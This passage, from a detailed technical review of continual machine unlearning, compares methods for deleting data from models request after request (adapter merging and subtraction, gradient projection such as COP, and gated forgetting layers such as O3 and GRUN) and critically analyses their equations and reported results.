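| Fused layers | 93.0 / 64.6 | 92.8 / 62.2 | 92.4 / 60.8 |

The paper's caption labels the second number as accuracy on the retained set, almost certainly by mistake. The second numbers match the forget-set scores in the paper's test of a single 1 percent request, where EUL scored 64.4 on the forget set and 100 on the retained set, and sharded retraining scored 90.4 and 98.1.

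On that reading, the fused layer lost 0.6 points of test accuracy between the first request and the third, while the reused layer lost 2.0. The fused layer also removed more of the targeted knowledge. Chen and Yang report the same advantage in the averages over all request orders, especially for longer sequences.

The fused layer's lead of 1.4 points in test accuracy is not much larger than the other variation in these results. The retrained model scored 91.3 after losing 3 percent of the data in this sequence, but 92.1 in a separate test after losing 10 percent. Removing less data should not hurt more, so differences of about a point can arise from chance or from the choice of reviews.

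The fused layer's lower score on the forget set is a worse result when the retrained model is the standard. The retrained model scores 90.0, so the reused layer, at 64.2, has already removed too much, and the fused layer has removed even more.

It is also odd that fusion increased forgetting, because the least-squares objective only fits the merged layer to reproduce the separate ones, which score around 64 percent on their own forget sets. The merged layer's score of 60.8 suggests that each separate layer also lowers accuracy on reviews from the other requests, and that these effects add up.

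### Adding and subtracting adapters

Adapters can be combined more simply by doing arithmetic on their weights, without any data. In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) add two adapters entry by entry, after multiplying one by λ and the other by 1 − λ. For LoRA this means averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately. With λ = ½ the merged update is ¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which includes the products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ that never occurred in training. If both adapters started from the same random A and changed it little, these products resemble B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, and the result is close to the average of the two updates. This may be why Zhang and colleagues got slightly better merges from adapters with the same starting values.

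A developer can make a model forget unwanted material by training an adapter on it in the ordinary way and then subtracting the adapter. Zhang and colleagues do this by reversing the sign of B alone, since reversing both matrices would change nothing, as (−B)(−A) = BA. They trained a LoRA for GPT-2 large on highly toxic comments and subtracted it this way. The share of toxic sentences among 1,000 samples fell from 5.8 to 0.1 percent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose only from 16.44 to 16.67.

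They also subtracted 0.4 times a toxic adapter's change from Alpaca-LoRA, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. Toxic answers to toxic instructions fell from 20 to 6 percent, while GPT-4's rating of the model's helpfulness on normal instructions fell from 7.87 to 7.63. Both experiments removed a tendency that the training examples shared. Deleting the facts in one person's documents is a different task, so success with toxicity is only weak evidence that subtraction can do it.

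*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023), which subtracts only an extracted part of a harmful adapter, calls the multiplier the most critical setting. Ordinary adapters are sensitive to it too. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Naive merging lowered the model's score by 10.5 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Scaled addition with a multiplier of 0.5 caused no measurable loss.

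With many requests, the company subtracts the sum of all the adapters. The survey *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) notes that plain subtraction can become unstable over several rounds. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) attributes worse performance on retained data to overlap between the fused adapters. Keeping the adapters separate and choosing among them for each input avoids this, but memory use grows with the number of requests.

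### Later tests of merging for deletion

In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested repeated subtraction on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each request, they fine-tune the image encoder on one class of images, reverse the change in the weights, and keep only the largest entries. To merge the requests, they add up the changes to each weight, then average only the changes with the same sign as the total.

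In a sequence of five deletions, plain averaging let the model regain some accuracy on forgotten classes. Accuracy on the first class fell from 64 percent to zero after its own deletion, but was back at 16 percent after the fifth. Accuracy on the fifth class fell only from 90 to 34 percent. With CATA, the first class stayed at zero and the fifth fell to 2 percent. However, CATA reduced accuracy on retained classes more, to 54.3 percent, compared with 57.8 under plain averaging and 59.4 in the original model.

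Lin and colleagues attribute the return of removed knowledge to conflicts between the changes, but dilution could explain much of it. After five requests, plain averaging leaves each change at a fifth of its original strength. Accuracy on the retained classes rose from 55.8 to 57.8 percent over the sequence, as would be expected if the model were moving back towards its original weights. CATA divides only by the number of changes with the agreed sign, so it dilutes each one less. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

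Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run the longest test in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, with up to 100 requests to models that process both images and text. Each request covers seven invented people with medical reports or labour contracts. For every request, they train a LoRA on the base model, with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on retained data. Their merging method, MCU, keeps the strongest directions of each update and scales down unusually large rows. It then adjusts the directions so that updates from different requests are less likely to cancel out. The table gives accuracy on questions about document images after 50 requests to Qwen2-VL-7B.

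| Method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| Same objective, applied request after request | 15.2 | 47.8 |
| Separate adapters, added directly | 47.9 | 80.7 |
| Separate adapters, merged with TIES | 39.5 | 78.8 |
| Separate adapters, merged with MCU | 31.4 | 85.4 |

TIES is an earlier merging method that resolves conflicts between individual weights. These results support the main idea behind EUL's fusion better than the IMDB experiment does. Training the same model repeatedly destroyed nearly half of the retained accuracy, while even adding separate adapters directly preserved most of it, although forgetting was weaker. The choice of merge matters more on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where none of the five older methods kept retained accuracy above 38.2 percent, compared with 68.0 in the original model and 67.4 with MCU. Retained accuracy eventually falls even with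 MCU, reaching 75.6 percent on Qwen2-VL after 100 requests. Neither this comparison nor the one with CATA includes the least-squares formula, so its performance over long sequences is unknown.

Wang and colleagues also left one adapter at a time out of a merge of 20. The model often recovered little of the knowledge that the missing adapter had suppressed, because the other 19 suppressed it too. The low forget-set score on IMDB suggested the same effect. This redundancy helps with deletion, but it means a company can't reliably reverse one request by removing its adapter. The adapters' updates overlapped 6.6 times as much in their output directions as in their input directions, so they seem to respond to different inputs but change the output in similar ways.

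Some of this overlap is useful. When Wang and colleagues made the directions from different requests strictly orthogonal and left the rest of MCU unchanged, forget-set accuracy rose from 31.4 to 32.8 percent and retained accuracy fell from 85.4 to 83.1 percent.

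## Keeping each new deletion from disturbing the others

Training a separate layer for each request keeps the deletions from interfering with one another until the layers are merged. Many methods instead keep training the same weights across requests, so each deletion starts from a model that earlier deletions have already changed.

### Why deletions interfere

Wuerkaixi and colleagues name two causes. The first, accumulative decline, occurs as losses add up from round to round. The second, cascading degradation, arises because deletion requests tend to resemble one another. They give the example of a technical blog with its own language model. When one blogger closes an account and the company deletes that person's posts from the model, the model also partly forgets other bloggers' posts with similar structure and content. If one of those bloggers leaves later, the company applies the full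 training schedule to posts the model has already partly forgotten.

A logistic model shows why this does harm. It gives an answer the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the answer's logit. Gradient ascent lowers log p, whose derivative with respect to z is 1 − p. The push on z grows from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.9 when p is 0.1, so, as with EUL's loss, it is strongest where little is left to forget.

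Suppose each training step lowers z by 1 − p. Starting from p = 0.9, five steps lower z by a total of 0.61, and p ends at 0.83. If an earlier deletion has already reduced p to 0.5, five steps lower z by 3.68, and p ends at 0.02. The larger change requires moving the weights much further, and other knowledge also depends on those weights.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues proved that, for a logistic model and two correlated forget sets, the second deletion by gradient ascent changes the weights more when it follows the first than when it starts from the original model. The proof assumes the same number of steps in both cases. A developer who stops once p reaches a target would need fewer steps for data that the first deletion had already partly removed, so the larger change is partly due to the fixed number of steps.

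NPO's damping helps only if the developer keeps using the original model as the reference. Suppose β = 1 and the original model gave an answer probability p₀ = 0.9, which has since fallen to p = 0.1. The answer then gets a weight of 0.2, so the push on its logit is 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18. If the developer resets p₀ to the current model's probability at the start of each request, the weight returns to 1 and the push to 0.9.

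The experimental evidence comes from TOFU, where Wuerkaixi and colleagues used NPO with a retain term to delete four authors at a time, five times in a row. Before each deletion, they found that the model's probability for the answers about to be deleted had already dropped well below its original value. They then made each of the five deletions separately on a fresh copy of the original model, tuning the training so that both versions forgot roughly the same amount as measured by ROUGE. The sequential deletions reduced utility more, and the gap grew with each request.

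Deleting the data from all requests so far at once lowered utility only mildly for the same amount of forgetting, so the quantity of deleted data does not explain the loss from sequential deletion. This favors handling requests in batches. A company can't do this for old requests, though, because it would have to keep the data it was supposed to delete.

Neither comparison isolates cascading degradation. A sequential deletion starts from an already damaged model, which may be easier to damage further. Also, model utility on TOFU is a harmonic mean, which falls faster once one of its scores is low. A sequence that alternated between BBC news articles and Harry Potter books provides better evidence that similarity matters. Deleting a Harry Potter book reduced the model's general ability less after a set of news articles than after another Harry Potter book.

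*FIT to Forget* (Xu et al.) describes a similar effect for individual words. Different requests share vocabulary, so each new deletion lowers the probability of the shared words again. Gradient ascent acts on every token of an answer, including ordinary words such as "author" and "born", which the model also needs to describe the authors it should remember.

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* that training on the retain set during a later deletion request can also bring back knowledge that an earlier request removed. They therefore want the loss on each earlier forget set to stay unchanged during later requests.

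### Smaller pushes on half-forgotten data

Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method, ALKN, trains the model to fit the forget set better, then subtracts 0.8 times the resulting change. It is meant to delete less where the model has already forgotten. The fitting loss alone would not do this, because its gradient on the logit also has size 1 − p, which is largest where the model has already forgotten.

ALKN therefore multiplies the loss on each token by a "soft label", 1/(1 + e^(−10(p − 1))), where p is the token's probability just before the request.

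| Probability before the request | Soft label | Push without the label | Push with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.5 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.00012 | 0.9 | 0.00011 |

A well-remembered token gets about 240 times the push of a nearly forgotten one with the labels, but only a ninth as much without them. The labels may do less to reduce the total change, because ALKN trains with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If the model has forgotten all parts of a request about equally, all the labels shrink together and Adam cancels most of the reduction.

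ALKN also tries to change different weights for each request. Training starts with all weights and gradually masks more of them until only 30 percent can still change. A running score determines which weights stay active. Weights that earlier requests changed get a lower score, and a lower learning rate if they remain active.

The published formula for this score seems to contain a sign error. The derivation in the appendix drops a minus sign between two steps. As published, the formula favours weights whose gradients on the forget set and the retain set have the same sign. Changing such a weight to fit the forget set better also fits the retain set better, so subtracting that change makes the model worse on both. The experiments may have used the correct version.

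In tests on Phi-1.5, removing the soft labels lowered utility more than removing either the masks or the slower learning rates, although the model also forgot more without the soft labels. Belieni and colleagues object to the masks because every input passes through the whole network, so two deletions can interfere even if they change entirely different weights. Masks also suit a LoRA poorly, because changing one number in A changes a whole column of the update BA.

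### One adapter, pushed away from its last state

Gao and colleagues use a single LoRA for all requests in their method, O3, to save computation. They start each deletion from the adapter that the previous one left behind, and they add a penalty that is meant to keep the requests apart:

L = L_answer + 0.1 · ‖B_oldᵀB‖²

L_answer is the ordinary loss for training towards refusals or random answers. B is the output-side matrix of the update BA (Gao and colleagues call this matrix A), and B_old is its value at the end of the previous request. The penalty sums the squared inner products between each column of B_old and each column of B, so it is zero when every new column is perpendicular to every old one.

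With a rank-1 adapter and two outputs, B is a single column. Let B_old be (0.6, 0.8).

| New B | Inner product with B_old | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the starting point | 1 | 0.1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.092 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |

The new adapter starts at B_old, where the inner product is 1, and the penalty pushes it away from there. This matters because O3 loads only the latest adapter at inference, without the old one alongside it. If the penalty reaches zero, the new adapter's output on any input is perpendicular to everything the old adapter could produce, so that layer keeps nothing of the change that carried out the earlier deletion. Judged by its equations, the orthogonal loss erases earlier deletions instead of protecting them.

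Earlier deletions may survive for other reasons. The penalty has a small weight, so some of the old direction probably remains. All requests on TOFU also train the adapter towards the same kind of refusal, so an adapter trained to refuse questions about the latest authors may well refuse questions about earlier ones, if O3's detector switches it on. The penalty also compares the adapter only with its previous state, so training on the third request can return to the directions of the first.

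Gao and colleagues seem to score each deletion only on its own request, so their main results don't show whether earlier deletions still hold after later ones. On TOFU, the original model's accuracy on the forget set is 85.0, 87.3 and 85.3 percent for the three requests, so the test questions must change each time.

The researchers also varied the penalty's weight on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and CLINC150, in which the model identifies the intent behind a short query, such as transferring money. The table gives accuracy after the last deletion request.

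| Penalty weight | ScienceQA, forget set | ScienceQA, retained | CLINC150, forget set | CLINC150, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.3 | 90.1 | 33.3 | 21.8 |
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 90.9 | 33.8 | 54.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 35.0 | 97.0 |
| 0.2 | 9.9 | 91.2 | 51.2 | 98.5 |

On ScienceQA, the penalty seems to improve forgetting by about six points, but this may be chance, because forget-set accuracy at the same adapter rank of 8 is 16.3 instead of 9.3 in a separate test of adapter sizes.

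The effect on CLINC150 is far too large for that. Without the penalty, the model lost most of its accuracy on intents it should have kept. A shared adapter may keep building on its last state until it disrupts everything nearby, while the penalty removes part of the old change at each request. If so, this removal protects retained knowledge but also puts earlier deletions at risk. Belieni and colleagues scored all requests so far together and found that O3 forgot weakly on TOFU, though they attribute this to its detector.

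### Updates that vanish on old inputs

Making a new update's output perpendicular to those of earlier updates doesn't stop it from acting on old inputs. To protect an earlier deletion, a method has to control which inputs the new update responds to. Suppose x = (1, 0) is the vector that reaches a layer for a deleted question, and the earlier deletion changed the layer's output only in the direction (1, 0). A new update with B = (0, 1) and A = (1, 1) still adds BAx = (0, 1) to the output for x. With A = (0, 1), Ax is zero, so the output does not change, whatever B is.

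Belieni and colleagues' method, Continual Orthogonal Projection or COP, does this while training the model's own weights. A linear layer turns an input x into Wx. If training adds ΔW to the weights, the output becomes Wx + ΔWx, so it stays the same exactly when ΔWx = 0. COP enforces this for the inputs from earlier forget sets in three steps:

1. After finishing a request, it runs the forget set through the model once more and records the vectors that enter each linear layer.
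2. It compresses these vectors into a few perpendicular unit vectors that cover most of them, and adds these to the ones from earlier requests as the columns of a matrix V.
3. During every later request, it replaces each layer's gradient G with G − (GV)Vᵀ, which removes the part of the gradient that acts on the directions in V.

For example, suppose V has the single column (0.6, 0.8) and one row of the gradient is (2, 1). Their inner product is 2, so COP subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the row and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The row's inner product with the protected input is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. An unprotected input such as (1, 0) still gets a change of 0.8, compared with 2 before the projection.

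The same argument extends to the whole network. The first layer receives the same tokens as before, and its update is zero on them, so its output is unchanged. The next layer therefore receives the same input as before, and its update is zero on that too. Attention and the other fixed operations also give the same results from the same inputs. This repeats through every layer, so the model gives exactly the answer it gave at the end of the earlier request. The result holds for training steps of any size and any number of later requests.

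COP projects the gradient of the retain term as well, so training on retained data can't restore a deleted answer through the protected directions. This training also can't correct an earlier deletion that went too far or not far enough, because COP preserves the model's behavior on the old forget set as it was when that deletion request ended.

*Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* describes a related method, ONPO, which stores gradients from earlier requests and makes each new NPO update perpendicular to them. On TOFU, ONPO balanced forgetting and utility better than gradient ascent or plain NPO. It protects earlier deletions less strongly than COP does, because a gradient describes the loss on a forget set as a whole. An update perpendicular to it can make some deleted answers more likely as long as others become less likely. Gradients also take more space. For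 a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, one gradient has 4.2 million numbers, compared with 2,048 for one direction in V.

### Where the guarantee becomes approximate

Belieni and colleagues state the layer-by-layer argument as a theorem with three conditions, and their experiments relax all of them.

| The theorem requires | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| The change finally made to the weights is zero on protected inputs | The optimizer and weight decay acted after the projection |
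| Training changes only projected linear weights | Training also changed embeddings and normalization gains, without projection |
| V covers every layer input of the deleted example | COP kept at most 256 new directions per layer for each request |

The optimizer matters because Adam rescales each gradient entry separately. Its first step keeps little more than the signs, so it would turn the projected row (0.8, −0.6) into roughly (1, −1), whose inner product with (0.6, 0.8) is −0.2 instead of zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, also changes the output on protected inputs.

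The third condition limits the guarantee, even in theory, to the exact texts in the forget set. A paraphrase of a deleted question produces different vectors, some of them partly outside the protected directions, so later requests can change how the model answers the paraphrase. Belieni and colleagues measured forgetting only with the questions used in training, so their results don't show how often this happens.

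### Gains over five requests

Belieni and colleagues split the TOFU task of forgetting 5 percent of the authors into five requests, each covering two authors and 40 questions. They tested COP with four objectives on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, including SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no reference model. Before any deletion, the model had a utility of 0.599 and a ROUGE of 0.83 on the combined forget set. The table shows the scores after the fifth request.

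| Objective | Utility alone | Utility with COP | Forget ROUGE alone | Forget ROUGE with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Refusal training | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

All four objectives include a retain term, but gradient ascent and refusal training still collapse without COP. Adding COP keeps most of the utility in both cases. Gradient ascent's forget ROUGE is 0.17 without COP because the model has collapsed. With COP it is 0.34, close to the 0.36 that Llama-2-7B scored before it was trained on the invented authors.

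The gains for NPO and SimNPO are modest, at 0.036 and 0.054. On the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, COP raised NPO's final utility from 0.456 to 0.571, but forget ROUGE also rose, from 0.21 to 0.33, so some of the utility gain may come from the model forgetting less.

COP makes no difference during the first request, when there are no earlier deletions to protect. Over the next four requests, utility fell from 0.524 to 0.159 with gradient ascent alone, but only from 0.526 to 0.461 with COP added. This supports the idea that COP reduces interference between deletions but does not change how much a single deletion lowers utility.

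The experiment doesn't show that protecting old deletions is what preserves utility. TOFU's questions are all alike, so directions taken from deleted authors probably also represent much of the text about retained authors. Blocking changes along these directions would protect retained knowledge directly and make every update smaller. Blocking the same number of random directions instead could help separate these effects.

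COP also had an advantage in tuning. For every setting of a base objective, Belieni and colleagues tried COP with several limits on the number of directions and, on TOFU, three compression levels. They picked the best run by its score after the final request. They ran each setting with only one random seed.

They repeated the comparison with RWKU, a benchmark about real people the model learned about in its original training. Each of the five requests was to remove knowledge of four people from the 3-billion-parameter Llama. COP raised the final utility of SimNPO from 0.620 to 0.720 and that of gradient ascent from 0.366 to 0.485. NPO ended at about 0.60 either way, though it removed more of the targeted knowledge with COP. The SimNPO and NPO scores exceed the original model's 0.497 because the retain term trains on the same questions later used to measure utility. The scores are therefore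 useful for comparing methods but are a poor measure of how much a deletion harms the model.

### Running out of directions

Every request adds directions to V, and none of them become free again. Llama-3.2-1B represents each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers. If each request adds the full 256 directions, the layers that receive these vectors have no free directions left after eight requests, and later deletions can't change those layers. In the TOFU experiment, the fifth request may have had only half of the directions available.

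A lower limit on directions per request leaves room for more requests but protects less. With a limit of 16, the same layers would have room for at least 128 requests. Belieni and colleagues tried limits of 16, 64 and 256, and utility after five requests rose with the limit for every objective. New deletions remained about equally effective, but five requests are too few to show what happens as the space fills up.

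A deletion request that resembles earlier ones can fail before the layer runs out of free directions. If the inputs from the new forget set lie entirely within the protected directions, the projected gradient is zero and the layer can't learn the deletion. Cascading degradation is also worst for similar requests, so the model may already have forgotten part of the data, but the company can't remove the rest through that layer.

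*Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* tests a longer sequence of deletions on a much smaller model, removing 30 of an image classifier's 100 classes one by one. For each deletion, the method trains a rank-4 LoRA adapter on that class and subtracts the adapter from the model's weights. Each new adapter may respond only to input directions that earlier adapters do not use. The classifier's last layer has 64 inputs, so sixteen rank-4 adapters are enough to use all of its input directions.

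| Requests | Retained accuracy, unconstrained | Retained accuracy, constrained | Forget-set accuracy, unconstrained | Forget-set accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 37.6 | 57.2 | 1.2 | 48.4 |
| 20 | 25.2 | 58.2 | 0.3 | 48.0 |
| 30 | 12.7 | 58.1 | 0.8 | 53.8 |

The original classifier scored 60.4 percent. With unconstrained adapters, the deletions worked but destroyed the classifier. Constraining the adapters to stay apart kept accuracy on the retained classes almost intact, but after 30 requests the model still recognised the deleted classes nearly as well as the others. Forgetting was already poor after ten requests, before the supply of free directions levelled off around the sixteenth, so a shortage of directions can't be the only reason. Keeping the adapters apart seems to have weakened the deletions from early on.

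### Applying the projection to an added layer

COP trains all of a model's weights, but its central step could also work with LoRA. The company would train a new adapter for each request, freeze the earlier ones, and define the new update as BA(I − VVᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. For a protected input x, (I − VVᵀ)x is zero, so the update has no effect on x whatever the values of B and A.

This arrangement meets two of the theorem's three conditions more easily than full training does. Adam and weight decay can change A and B freely because the projection comes after them, and the embeddings and normalization gains are frozen with the base model. The third condition, coverage, is still not fully met because V can't contain every direction that the deleted texts and their paraphrases use. Belieni and colleagues did not test adapters, so the improvements in their experiments may not carry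 over in full.

The image classifier experiment builds its projection into the adapter in the same way. Projecting the adapter only after training can move the weights to a point where the deletion no longer works well. With the projection in place from the start, training can search for a solution among the directions that are still free. The image classifier method takes its protected directions from the earlier adapters, whereas COP takes them from the data. If an old input is (1, 1) and the old adapter responds only to the first number, a new adapter can avoid that direction by responding only to the second number and still change the output for that input.

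The projection works poorly for a single LoRA that is trained further on each request, as in O3. The adapter's second matrix, B, receives the vector Ax, which has only as many entries as the adapter's rank. At rank 8, one forget set would probably use all eight directions. Protecting them all would stop B from changing at all, but without that protection, further training of B would alter the output on old inputs.

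As with any LoRA, the company can add the projected update to the base weights, but it also has to keep V for later requests. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, V's 256 directions take up 524,288 numbers, sixteen times as many as a rank-8 LoRA. V is computed from the deleted data, much like the inner-product matrices in EUL's merge.

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) applies projection to the model's hidden vectors instead of its updates. For each request, the method finds the part of the forget set's vectors that lies outside the directions of the retained data, derives a projection matrix from that part, and combines it with the matrix from earlier requests.

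Projected adapters also depend on the order of the requests, because the company records the protected inputs while all the earlier adapters are active. If it later removes one of these adapters, for instance to reverse a mistaken deletion, the inputs to the following layers change. These inputs may then have parts outside the protected directions, which later adapters can act on.

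## Deciding when the forgetting layer should act

COP and its relatives protect other inputs by restricting what an update can respond to. A gate leaves the update alone and controls how much of it each input receives. With a LoRA, the output of a weight matrix becomes

W₀x + w · BAx

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the gate computes by comparing the user's prompt with the deleted data. At w = 0 the base model answers unchanged, and at w = 1 the unlearning layer acts at full strength. A layer that would ruin the model if it were always on can then be harmless, provided the gate recognises the right prompts.

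### How O3 recognises deleted data

O3, the method of Gao and colleagues, pairs its LoRA with a detector. This is a separate language model, RoBERTa-large, about a twentieth the size of the Llama-2-7B model it serves. Each deletion request adds a small adapter to the detector, and training uses only the forget set:

1. The program hides 15 percent of the tokens in each text and runs this masked view through the detector. It runs the complete text through a second, slowly updated copy.
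2. At every layer, it compares each masked text with all the complete texts in the batch and turns the similarities into probabilities. The contrastive entropy loss is the entropy of these probabilities.
3. It scores a text at each layer by its Mahalanobis distance from the forget set as a whole, minus 1,000 times its cosine similarity to the closest single text in the forget set.
4. The scores from all layers form a list. A one-class support vector machine draws a sphere around the forget set's lists, and a new prompt's distance from the surface of that sphere measures how unlike the deleted data it is.

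The entropy in step 2 is low when one probability dominates. For three texts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it is 0.90, and for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 0.11. Training lowers this entropy, so each masked text comes to resemble only one complete text. The loss doesn't specify which one, so the method relies on a masked text resembling its own original from the start. A second loss, for predicting the hidden words, preserves RoBERTa's existing knowledge of language.

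The Mahalanobis distance in step 3 accounts for the forget set's spread. If the forget set has a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a vector two units from the mean scores 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. The calculation uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, and that inverse doesn't exist when there are fewer texts than the 1,024 numbers in each RoBERTa vector. Every request in the three main experiments had too few texts, so the code must use some workaround. Gao and colleagues add the cosine term because they don't fully trust the distance on small or biased forget sets.

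### From a distance to a weight

To convert the distance into w, Gao and colleagues first measure it for all the forget-set texts, including a fifth that they held back from training. They fit a bell curve to each group and mix the two. Let p be the share of the mixed curve below the prompt's distance, and p′ the share below its mirror image on the other side of the median. Then

w = sigmoid(10 · (1 − |p − p′|))

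where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the mixed curve is a single normal distribution, the weights are as follows.

| Distance from the median, in standard deviations | Weight w |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.50 |

The weight never falls below 0.5, because the sigmoid of zero is one half. As written, the formula never switches the LoRA off, so a question about cooking still gets the forgetting layer at half weight. The ScienceQA experiment fits this reading. When Gao and colleagues varied the multiplier between 1 and 100, accuracy stayed at 78.5 percent on CommonsenseQA and about 80.8 percent on OpenbookQA, as it would if unrelated questions always got the same half weight. With a hard switch, which detaches the LoRA, accuracy was 79.2 and 83.0 percent.

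The hard switch forgot much less than the soft weight, leaving 38.0 percent accuracy on the forget set compared with 9.3 percent. This is difficult to explain, because the switch attaches the full LoRA whenever a text's distance lies within the forget set's own range, which should include every text in the forget set.

A forgetting layer applied at half weight can still have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues, whose Rotation Control Unlearning reuses O3's detector, varied the weight on their own LoRA. On ScienceQA, forgetting began at a weight of about 0.15 and was complete at 0.45. These figures may not transfer to O3, because their LoRA changes the model differently. But a soft weight with such a narrow transition behaves much like a switch. Their version of the weight does go to zero for low scores, but the cutoff is 10⁻⁸⁰ on ScienceQA and 0.2 on TOFU, so it needs tuning for each dataset.

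After several requests, O3 has a single LoRA but one detector adapter per request. It runs each prompt through every detector and scales the LoRA by the largest resulting weight.

### Doing without a retain set

Normally, the LoRA is also trained on retained data so that it changes only the intended answers. O3 omits this data, so its LoRA can affect other answers too, and it uses a detector to limit when the LoRA is applied. The detector models only the forget set, so it needs no counterexamples. Omitting retained data halves the training data on TOFU, from 1,280 examples to 640.

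Gao and colleagues also tested how much the older methods depend on retained data. With only 5 percent of the ScienceQA retain set, about 250 examples, all of these methods lost a good deal of accuracy on retained questions. Replacing 90 percent of the set with general questions from CommonsenseQA caused a similar loss.

### O3's results by request

The experiments cover three tasks and seven datasets. O3 makes the model forget authors in TOFU, school subjects in ScienceQA and groups of intents in CLINC150. CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and two sentence-comparison datasets, MRPC and RTE, test other abilities. On TOFU, an answer counts as correct if it is closer in meaning to the true answer than to the false alternatives.

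| Request | Forget set before | Forget set after | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, first | 85.0 | 12.5 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| TOFU, second | 87.3 | 15.8 | 85.8 | 85.0 |
| TOFU, third | 85.3 | 15.5 | 85.8 | 84.9 |
| CLINC150, work | 100.0 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| CLINC150, travel | 100.0 | 50.5 | 99.8 | 94.1 |
| CLINC150, home | 99.9 | 40.6 | 99.8 | 97.8 |

On TOFU, O3 forgets about as much as a model destroyed by gradient ascent, which scores 17.1 on the third forget set, but O3 loses less than a point on retained authors. Its accuracy on real authors and world facts falls by at most 0.2 points. The result on CLINC150 is weaker, since after the second request the model still recognises half of the intents it should have forgotten. On ScienceQA, a run at the same LoRA rank left accuracy at 7.3 percent on biology, 3.1 percent on physics, 5.5 percent on chemistry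 and 16.3 percent on economics.

Gao and colleagues also split 5 percent of the TOFU authors into five requests. Over the sequence, O3's forget-set accuracy rose from 13.0 to 17.0 percent and its retained accuracy fell from 85.7 to 85.2 percent. For the strongest competitor, refusal training with a more elaborate optimizer, forget-set accuracy rose from 24.4 to 54.2 percent and retained accuracy fell from 84.2 to 75.2 percent. As in their other tests, each score seems to cover only the latest request.

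### GRUN: a gate inside the model

Ren, Dai and colleagues, in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, introduced GRUN in 2025. It has no separate detector. A small function g reads the model's own hidden vector h at the last token of the prompt, and its output scales a change to that vector:

h′ = h + g(h) · Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R picks out four directions, and Wh + b gives the values that h should have in those directions. Suppose R picks out only the first number in h, h is (3, 5) and the target is 0. The full correction is (−3, 0). The gate scales this correction, so h becomes (0, 5) when the gate is 1 and (2.94, 5) when it is 0.02. GRUN does this at three of the later layers, and for Llama 3.1 8B the additions are about 0.001 percent of the model's parameters.

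GRUN trains its gate together with the correction, using forget-set examples labelled 1 and retained examples labelled 0. With NPO as the forgetting objective, the three gates averaged 0.99 to 1.00 on the forget set and 0.02 to 0.09 on retained data. Without the labels, all three gates stayed fully open on both. Unlike O3, GRUN therefore depends on retained data, and its gate can fail on subjects missing from that data. After GRUN was trained on invented authors, the model sometimes could not say who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

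In a test of forgetting 5 percent of the TOFU authors, GRUN with NPO lowered ROUGE on the forget set to 0.02, compared with 0.20 for NPO applied to the whole model. Average ROUGE on the questions the model should still answer was 0.89, compared with 0.75 for whole-model NPO and 0.94 before unlearning. The forget-set score of 0.02 is too low for the model to closely match a retrained one.

Ren and colleagues train a separate gate and correction for each request in a sequence, then add up all the gated corrections and multiply the sum by a coefficient c. In their longest test, utility stayed above 0.5 after 11 rounds, whereas plain NPO fell below 0.5 after six, but 0.5 is a low threshold for a model that may have started above 0.9. The coefficient shrinks as requests accumulate, which also weakens the one correction that a forget-set question should trigger. Ren and colleagues tune c on the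 forget data because they assume the developer has it, but a company that has honoured earlier deletion requests no longer has the data from those requests.

### CURaTE: refusing without a layer

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) keeps the gate but drops the unlearning layer. Before deployment, a sentence embedder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, is trained on 6,000 general-knowledge questions. It is trained to give each question a vector similar to that of its paraphrase and different from those of similarly worded questions with different answers.

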